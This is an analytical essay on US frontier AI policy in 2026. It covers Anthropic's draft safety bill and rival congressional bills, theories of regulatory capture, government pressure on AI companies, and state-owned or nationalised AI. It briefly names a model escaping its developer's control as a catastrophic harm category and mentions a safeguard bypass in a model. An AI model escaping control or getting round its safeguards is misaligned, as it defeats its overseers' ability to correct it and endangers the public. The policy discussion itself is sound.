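Anthropic wrote its own bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let outside evaluators review them. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

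Anthropic has proposed an AI safety bill that would let the government block a model only if large-scale harm was both foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

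*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill put the company's business interests ahead of safety and could make a dangerous model harder to block. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi, objected that Anthropic was offering preemption in return for some transparency and little enforcement. But Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had proposed, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write rules.

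Bullock also suggested a good reason for those weaknesses, since a president who disliked a company could abuse strong shutdown powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after Commerce's June letter led it to switch off Fable and Mythos. But that experience also gave it a selfish reason to want a judge involved, and the bill's text can't show which reason mattered more.

Sacks attacked the bill from the opposite side, saying it would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the June policy framework behind the bill, which covers developers of very large models only if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The leaked draft may have set a lower threshold.

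Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics on October 18. He said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it to give states a clearer role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. Anthropic would also reconsider the risk thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi, quotes Cimino's explanation that some members of Congress won't support a bill unless it limits regulation somewhere. Zvi found the response inadequate, arguing that a company that opens with a compromise is likely to end up with something weaker.

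On November 30, Dario Amodei published an outline for a stronger law. Developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". The outline goes well beyond the October bill, but it gives principles rather than legal text, so it does not show how Anthropic would rewrite the disputed clauses.

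### Who could block a model?

By early December, Congress had three main bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

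| Bill | Who could block a model | On what proof |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | None needed, because a developer must get approval before release |
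| SAFE AI Act | The government, in an emergency | A "serious and immediate danger" |

Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion or 50 people, which some critics focused on, is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The July version of the Act defines a catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Act covers more kinds of weapons than Anthropic's bill, including chemical and nuclear ones.

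The bigger difference is that Anthropic's bill keeps a model available until Commerce persuades a judge to block it, while the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary block it first, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one. The developer can then demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can appeal to a court.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have suspended Anthropic's Fable model in June if he found an imminent catastrophic risk. He would normally have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and to state the conditions for lifting the order. Under Anthropic's bill, he would have had to convince a judge that a bypass that exposed a few software flaws threatened $1 billion in damage, which would have been difficult on the public evidence. The MONITOR Act would have required Anthropic to get approval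 before releasing Fable.

The SAFE AI Act's standard sounds easier to meet than a $1 billion threshold, but a lot depends on how the final text defines "serious". Rep. Sara Jacobs' office also promises due process for developers and fines for violations in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

These bills are unlikely to become law soon. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds in each chamber required to override a veto.

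### Where the companies disagree

Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, funded opposite sides in the Bores race. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, so his donations don't prove the company's position, but voters and legislators may not notice the difference. Nvidia wants to sell more advanced chips to China, while Anthropic has called for tighter export controls on them. Investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz own shares in many young companies, which are less able to afford audits and compliance staff than large developers are.

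The companies agree more about infrastructure. They generally favour faster permits and better access to electricity, which help all of them. Some also want to limit sudden government action. OpenAI asked for a predictable release process after the GPT-5.6 delay, and Anthropic's bill would have required the Commerce Department to go to court.

In September, Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis briefly supported him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

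### When officials object to a company's views

Trump publicly criticised the September calls within two days. He asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would suit it.

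Officials are free to argue with companies, and neither Sacks nor Trump attached a threat to those remarks. But Sacks was a senior White House adviser at the time, and Trump controls the agencies that issue export licences and sign contracts. In its risk memo on Anthropic, the Pentagon also counted the company's statements to the press against it, so a developer could reasonably worry about the consequences of disagreeing.

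The criticism does not seem to have changed Anthropic's position. Amodei signed Trump's voluntary accord on September 29 but was still calling for binding limits two months later. A company with less money or more federal business might have kept quiet.

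## Has AI policy been captured by the industry?

Nobody has proved a case of the AI industry capturing American policy, though capture is plausible in a few cases. Policy is captured when an industry's influence gives it a lasting tilt towards the industry's interest and away from the public's. There is plenty of evidence that AI companies influence American policy, and they spend heavily on lobbying and elections, but this spending doesn't show that they get policies that harm the public.

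### Stigler's theory

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He was challenging the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public.

Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: money, limits on new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products or encourage complementary ones, and help with fixing prices. He thought established firms often prefer limiting new competitors to receiving money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it.

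One of Stigler's examples was the regulation of trucks in the early 1930s, when they were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, he found that states with longer average rail journeys, where trucks threatened the railways least, allowed heavier trucks.

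*George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, notes that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now closely associate it with him. Stigler later wrote that scholars should infer a policy's true purpose from its effects. But almost every policy makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

### What a claim of capture has to show

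Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Someone who claims that an industry has captured a policy should:

- give an account of the public interest that others could challenge and prove wrong
- show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

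Showing that an industry had a motive to influence policy, or benefited from it, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law governing the railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to come to share the railways' view. The letter records only his prediction, though scholars have repeatedly quoted it as evidence of capture.

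Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which the public still gains from a regulation but less than it should, from strong capture. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or completely replaced it. Suppose a government review of new AI models would catch ten serious flaws, and companies successfully lobby for a shorter review that catches seven. If the shorter review had no other advantage, that would be weak capture. If the companies instead turned the review into a barrier that kept out every new competitor, and the resulting higher prices did more harm than the flaws would have, that would be strong capture.

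Stigler mostly worried about industries that obtain regulation. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken or remove regulation that serves the public. They cite preemption of state laws as a common way to do this.

They accept that their test will miss some real cases, because companies rarely leave a record of trying to make policy worse for the public. This is a particular problem for AI policy, because officials and executives discuss much of it in private.

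### Influence through ideas and expertise

A company can influence officials without offering them anything. Officials who spend years talking to an industry may adopt its assumptions and stop considering other approaches. Carpenter and Moss, following the legal scholar James Kwak, call this cultural capture. They apply the same three-part test to it, so an official who sincerely comes to agree with a company is captured only if the company set out to produce a harmful policy that way.

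Officials also need the companies' knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know little about AI turn to dominant companies that have their own interests in the outcome. For example, the flaw behind the export order against Anthropic's Fable model came to light through researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells competing models. The Commerce Department said it relied on its own evaluation, but it learned of the flaw from the industry.

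In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied these kinds of influence through 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a threat to winning a race with China | 15 |
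| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding details of how a model was trained | 9 |
| Status, such as officials' deference to technical experts or famous executives | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They were more concerned about weak rules, or none, than about rules that keep out competitors. Only three interviews covered the use of regulation to affect competition.

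The study is better evidence of what informed people believed than of what companies achieved. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random or contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Only two interviewees had a government background, both in Congress. The counts don't measure how well each method works.

Some of the experts' answers are now out of date. One expert said companies weren't trying to use regulation against competitors because they had yet to turn AI into a successful business. Anthropic's sales have since grown to billions of dollars a quarter. Only four experts thought political donations were already important, but AI groups went on to spend heavily on the 2026 midterms.

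### What newer studies add

An industry could capture an agency by overwhelming it with technical material that only the industry can assess. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. In comments of the same length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many.

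Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture policy. But a company that keeps its best information secret would also have few sources to cite, so this result is compatible with the information management that Wei's experts described. Citations also do not show which comments officials acted on. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that one Commerce Department agency said it had listened to public concerns about open AI models but did not show how the comments had affected its report.

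In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues call capture by AI companies and governments an emergency. They found 249 examples of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, mostly about the United States and Europe. They say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

Their count depends heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The articles were also difficult to judge. The two people who labelled each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their answers. Some of the labels also cover conduct that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture, such as breaking copyright law, which can harm the public without changing any policy.

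### Testing three policies

The White House received 10,068 comments before it published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that technology companies mostly wanted light regulation and a federal override of state laws, while civil society groups stressed accountability and protection from harm.

*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University, shows that the final plan closely matched several of the companies' requests. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan proposed exploring one. OpenAI asked for exemptions from environmental reviews, and the plan included some for data centres. These matches suggest that officials borrowed from the companies' comments, although someone in government could have had the same ideas.

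It is less clear that the companies changed the plan's direction. Trump had ordered the removal of barriers to American AI leadership in January, before the White House asked for comments. Dinesh suggests that the industry's influence was limited because the plan called for stronger enforcement of chip export controls, although Google, OpenAI and Meta had asked for looser controls. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the Commerce Department had already announced in May the end of the Biden-era rule that Google and OpenAI criticised.

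Judging whether policy has been captured also requires a measure of the public interest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed as the measure, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Environmental law sets goals for data centres, but it also allows agencies to exempt some kinds of project from full reviews. Faster permits might well benefit the public, and nobody has shown that these exemptions would do more harm than good.

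**Overriding state AI laws.** The public interest is easier to gauge here, because the Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation almost unanimously in July 2025. Trump still issued an order against state AI laws in December, and OpenAI, Amazon and Google had all asked for some form of federal override. This looks more like corrosive capture than any other part of federal AI policy.

Even so, senators may have rejected that ban without wanting to protect every state law. Trump and his advisers opposed heavy regulation for their own reasons, and no published document shows that a company's request led to the order. The companies also haven't gotten what they wanted from Congress, where the main bills now let states keep stronger laws. Carpenter and Moss define capture as a consistent or repeated shift in policy, and one order that repealed no state law doesn't meet that definition.

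Companies worked closely with the White House on the June 2026 order on reviewing models, and the review period shrank from 90 days in a draft to 30 in the final text, so industry influence is quite likely. But there is no public evidence that a 90-day review would catch dangers that a 30-day review would miss, so it is unclear whether the change hurt the public or only saved time.

### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

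In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Critics of the industry usually make the opposite accusation, that it wins regulation that is too weak.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had no reason to hurt startups because many of them were its customers. He also pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

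Sacks's theory is reasonable in general. If a law required every developer to pay for a $5 million safety audit each year, the audit would take half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million a year, but only about 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's similar point that drug testing can benefit patients and still be much easier for large companies to afford. One of Wei's experts added that a large company might want its existing safety practices written into law so that competitors have to pay for them too.

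A revenue threshold that fully exempts startups removes most of this advantage over them. It would not protect a larger competitor that publishes its models' weights from a law requiring developers to control how people use their models after release. Another of Wei's experts doubted that regulation adds much of a barrier when training a leading model can already cost a billion dollars.

A lack of regulation can also favour established companies, which can release new models quickly and extend their lead without waiting for an auditor. If nobody independently checks safety claims, a bank choosing between two developers may pick the more famous one.

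Anthropic openly lobbied for regulation and funded candidates who support it, so it clearly acted deliberately. But to establish capture, Sacks would also have to show that the rules it obtained were worse for the public, and his accusation did not do that. His firm invested in many of the kinds of companies he said he was protecting, but that doesn't settle whether his accusation is true.

A year later, critics accused Anthropic of wanting too little regulation, because its draft bill would override some state laws and require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Both accusations can be true, since a company might want rules that are expensive for its competitors but rarely interfere with its own releases. Anthropic's sincere fear of AI disasters and its distrust of this administration would also explain these positions.

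*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may all want rules that protect their work from AI. Such rules could leave the public worse off even if every AI company opposed them.

### Has the government captured the companies?

Stigler also asked when the state singles out an industry "to be used for alien purposes". The AI companies' behaviour since 2025, particularly the terms on which they supply their models, offers some evidence of this.

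In June 2025, OpenAI required government users to follow its usage policies. Eight months later, it accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term. Pressure probably contributed, since OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its federal business for refusing. But OpenAI also wanted the contract, and it had been loosening its limits on military use for years. In January 2024, two years before the Pentagon demanded the new term, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed a general ban on military use from its policies.

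Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use during negotiations in 2025, then accepted heavy losses rather than give up the last two. After the Commerce Department restricted its models, Anthropic added a stricter filter to Fable and promised officials early access to future models. Those promises could have a lasting effect on how Anthropic releases its products, although the company says it was already doing some of what it promised.

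Companies' public positions are harder to interpret. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. By March 2025, OpenAI wanted a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government, and its submission for the AI Action Plan began with a quotation from Trump (OpenAI, 2025). It may have been trying to please the new president, but lighter regulation also suited its business. Anthropic kept calling for binding rules after the government had punished it twice, and OpenAI publicly criticised the limits on GPT-5.6 while complying with them.

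There is even less evidence of government influence on staffing. Trump's intervention probably helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, days after resigning. But Nvidia mainly designs chips, and no frontier AI company is known to have changed its leadership at the government's request.

The government has changed some important decisions at these companies without controlling them. A company the government controlled would not have sued the Pentagon, and probably would not have funded candidates who want stricter laws than the president does.

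### When the government acts against a leading company

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and the Commerce Department forced the company's newest models offline. These actions would be strange if the largest AI companies had captured the government. They might make more sense if some companies had captured it and were using it against a competitor, as Stigler thought the railways had done to truckers.

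OpenAI gained from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and its president had donated heavily to a political network that opposes the kind of regulation Anthropic wants. But Carpenter and Moss consider evidence of benefit and motive insufficient to show capture. No public evidence shows that OpenAI asked the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic, and the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after restricting Fable.

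Amazon is more directly connected to the action against Fable, because its chief executive reportedly raised the flaw with the White House. But hurting a competitor seems an unlikely motive, since Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

Officials may also have acted for their own reasons, and one of the two courts in the Pentagon dispute found that they had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. An official who punishes a company for criticising him may help its competitors even if none of them asked him to. That would still be favouritism, and possibly illegal, but it would not be capture by the industry.

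## How does this differ from state-owned AI?

State-owned AI consists of models that a government body or state-controlled company builds or runs. None of the leading American developers fits that description. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on its own schedule in June 2026 and accepted the consequences, and Anthropic took the Pentagon to court. The head of a state-owned company would probably lose their job for doing either.

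Several arrangements lie between a private company and a government department. The table shows who usually has each power in a country with elections and independent courts, though contracts can change the details.

| | Who appoints the managers | Who decides what to build and release | Who takes the profit or loss | Who sees the weights | Who answers in court or at elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
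| Private firm under pressure | The board | The firm, knowing what officials want | Shareholders | The firm | The firm; officials only if someone can prove the pressure |
| Minority stake | The board, with the state voting its shares | The firm | Shareholders, including the state | The firm, unless the terms say otherwise | The firm; the agency for buying the stake |
| Golden share | The board, sometimes with a state nominee on it | The firm, unless the state vetoes a listed decision | Private shareholders | The firm, unless the terms say otherwise | The firm; the officials who use the veto |
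| State-owned company | A ministry or state fund | Managers who answer to the state | Mostly the public | The firm and any agency the government chooses | The firm; the politicians who control it |
| Government laboratory | An agency, or a contractor it hires | The agency that pays for it | The public | The government | The agency, within limits; the politicians above it |

Full government ownership can make it harder to go to court. Americans can sue a federal agency only where Congress has allowed it, so if the government took over OpenAI, someone harmed by ChatGPT might have a harder time suing than they would now. Officials would also no longer face lawsuits from the company itself. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon because it is a separate company, whereas a national laboratory can't realistically sue the department that funds it.

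### China

China's AI developers are less state-owned than people often assume. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private technology companies, though state support has made them more competitive.

The Chinese government has bought special management shares in some of these companies, which are small stakes that carry large rights. Sayari (2026), a corporate-intelligence firm, describes them as a way for media companies to raise outside money while the government keeps its influence. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to demand a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). Asia Fund Managers reported that a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary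 and could name one of its three directors. In January 2023, another state entity bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over a video service and a web browser.

ByteDance and Alibaba also build leading AI models, but the Chinese government bought these stakes in particular subsidiaries, mainly to control online content. The stakes are weak evidence that it directs how the companies build their models. One director out of three can learn a lot and raise objections, but the other two can outvote that director.

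Beyond these shares, state-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). Foreign investors' share of Chinese venture capital deals fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. A Chinese AI startup that doesn't want the state as an investor may therefore have few other sources of funding.

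DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a ciw.news newsletter article that draws on press reports. Tencent and the other commercial investors got no votes and can't sell their stakes for five years. A state AI fund invested only about 1 billion yuan but got voting rights and can sell at any time.

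At DeepSeek's valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion, 1 billion yuan would buy roughly a quarter of 1% of the company. ciw.news infers that the state now has direct influence over DeepSeek's plans and licensing. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls about 84%, so the fund can't overrule him without a veto, and the article doesn't report one. Jiang (2026) also emphasises Liang's control in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a round more than twice as large that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. If that was a later round, the state may now own more.

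The Communist Party also has branches inside companies, and its constitution calls for one wherever there are at least three party members. In a state-owned company the party committee decides major questions, while in a private one it mainly checks that the company follows the law and party policy. A branch at a private AI developer therefore has no formal power to decide which models the company releases.

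The Chinese government can also control private developers without shares or party branches. It has begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models. Washington had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models a month earlier, also without owning any of the company. But Anthropic can sue the government and fund opposition candidates, which a Chinese developer can't realistically do.

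### The Gulf, Switzerland and American laboratories

In the Gulf, the state often owns the developer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, classifies Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, as state-backed. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025, with the crown prince as chairman.

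Even a state-backed developer can face pressure from another government. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. In late 2023, G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it a few months later.

Switzerland's Apertus shows what a public developer can do with a modest budget. Researchers at two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre. They trained its largest version on up to 4,096 chips (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They published the weights, the training code and the scripts for preparing the data. The training data left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI use.

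The supercomputing centre provided more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), according to EPFL's *Apertus*. At $3 an hour, renting that much computing would cost about $30 million. OpenAI raised roughly 4,000 times that amount in early 2026.

Apertus, Switzerland's public AI model, is useful but well behind the leading private models. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). People downloaded it more than four million times in its first year, but weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive (Ibrahim, 2026). Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it isn't meant to compete with private frontier models and argues that Switzerland can't count on access to foreign AI. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* gives the June shutdown of Claude models under American export controls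 as the prominent example of this risk. Washington's pressure on one company has therefore strengthened the case for public AI elsewhere.

The US government mostly buys its general-purpose models. Its national laboratories build some models for science, such as Argonne's AuroraGPT, but none competes with ChatGPT or Claude. The government doesn't manage all of these laboratories directly. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories for the Energy Department, according to the acknowledgements in *AI Sovereignty* (2026).

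Public control also doesn't guarantee quality. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot that gave unreliable legal advice, then shut it down, according to Lu and colleagues.

### Does a minority stake change how a company behaves?

Research on other industries suggests that a minority state stake can improve a company's returns and increase its investment, although the effect depends on what the company needs. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, 2013) studied listed companies in Brazil, where the national development bank buys minority stakes. Companies in which the bank held a stake earned higher returns on their assets, and those that were short of money but had good opportunities also invested more. The benefits were smaller for members of large business groups, and they shrank as Brazil's financial and legal institutions improved.

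This probably doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which can raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors. It may apply better to Intel, which was short of cash when the government took a stake in it.

*Government Ownership and the Cost of Debt* (Borisova and colleagues, 2015) compared the interest rates on companies' bonds in 43 countries from 1991 to 2010. Companies with government shareholders generally paid more to borrow, which the researchers attribute to political interference in investment. During financial crises they paid less, presumably because lenders expected a rescue. This partly supports the worry that a public stake in OpenAI would make lenders expect a bailout, but mainly once the company or the economy was in trouble.

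Neither study establishes cause and effect, because governments choose which companies to invest in. Both also measured financial outcomes, which matter less for frontier AI than whether a company delayed a dangerous product or softened its public criticism of officials. Neither study measured those behaviors.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AI

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would bring frontier AI research into a single project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers how such a project could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. It suggests the government could use emergency economic powers to get a similar result without formally nationalising the companies.

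A single project would end the race between American companies. It could hold back a dangerous model without losing customers to a competitor, and it would have one set of weights to guard instead of five. The security benefit is uncertain, because foreign spies would also have only one target, and Soviet agents did infiltrate the Manhattan Project.

The safety argument also depends on other countries. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that a race between the United States and China would lead to AI that neither could control. A single American project might end the domestic race while making the international one worse.

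*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that centralisation may be crucial to preserving the state's monopoly on violence. This would be a serious argument if one company's AI became powerful enough to threaten the government. But a single project would give the same power to whoever ran the government, and there would be no competing developer to refuse an abusive order or offer the public an alternative. The danger of concentrated power seems to me a stronger objection to centralisation than the cost.

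### Full nationalisation

Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs shouldn't control something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* makes the narrower proposal that the government should turn the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Under either proposal, managers would have no private shareholders pushing for an early release, and voters would know which politicians to blame.

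Taking over successful companies would be extremely expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $3.25 trillion, roughly 120 times the value of all the stakes the government had announced since January 2025. The president would also need authorization from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. A failed company would be much cheaper to buy, which makes the Schneier proposal more realistic.

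Nationalisation would also remove a check on the government. If Anthropic had been a federal agency in February 2026, Hegseth could have ordered it to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Supporters of nationalisation can reply that elected officials should set those limits, but Congress has not filled the gaps in surveillance law that worried Anthropic.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer objects that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control, always for similar reasons. That is a good reason to be sceptical of such calls, but AI could still be more dangerous than earlier technologies.

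Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CBS he found it "very strange" that private companies were building advanced AI, according to Xataka's *¿Por qué esto no lo está construyendo el Gobierno?*. But he would not hand his company to the government and prefers joint governance by several governments. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, suspects that AI companies want the state involved so that it will take on their legal liabilities, such as those over copyright, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026).

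### A public developer alongside private ones

The government could instead build its own models and leave the private companies alone. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable AI systems.

A public developer would make agencies less dependent on companies they might come into conflict with. It would also give the government engineers who could judge technical disputes. In June, for example, they could have tested how serious the flaw in Fable was without relying on Amazon or Anthropic. Because a public developer would add a competitor to the market, it would concentrate power less than a single national project would.

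State-owned AI would do little about dangerous private models, and keeping up with the frontier would cost far more than Apertus did. Staffing would also be difficult. DeepSeek raised money mainly because competitors were recruiting its researchers, according to ciw.news, and competitors could more easily hire researchers away from a laboratory that paid government salaries. Lu and colleagues suggest starting with small projects, because teams learn to train models by doing it and a country that waits will find it harder to catch up.

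### "Soft nationalization"

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, predicted that the US government would gradually increase its control over AI companies without taking them over. They listed thirteen sets of policy tools, from inspections and contracts to customer approval, golden shares and full acquisition. They expected officials to combine these as security concerns grew, and to nationalise a company only as a last resort. They did not present this as a recommendation.

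Much of this has happened. Officials approved the first GPT-5.6 customers one by one, and the government became a shareholder in Intel. But Cheng and Katzke assumed that the government would act to protect national security, and that motive doesn't explain everything it has done since. Trump's demand for a share of Nvidia's sales to China was partly about money, and one court found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech.

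This approach lets officials deal with a particular danger while private developers keep competing. But it also lets officials single out one company without a public rule, as they did with Fable.

The term is rather broad. One reader objected that ordinary contracts and some forms of oversight shouldn't count as nationalization of any kind, and the respondent agreed that the label didn't suit many of the individual tools. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly warns that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains.

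### Control without responsibility

State ownership usually makes it clear who is responsible for a decision. Informal influence can let officials control a decision while the company takes the blame. OpenAI and the White House, for example, gave different accounts of who controlled the GPT-5.6 launch. Suppose that while the launch was limited, criminals had attacked a hospital through a flaw the model could have found. OpenAI could have blamed the officials who asked for the delay, and the officials could have replied that OpenAI had chosen to wait. If a federal laboratory had built the model, the head of its department would have had to explain the delay to Congress.

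A state-owned project can also be secret. The government controlled the Manhattan Project and kept much of its funding in an account hidden from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Voters couldn't hold anyone responsible for a project they didn't know existed. People in Saudi Arabia know that the crown prince chairs Humain, but they can't vote him out.

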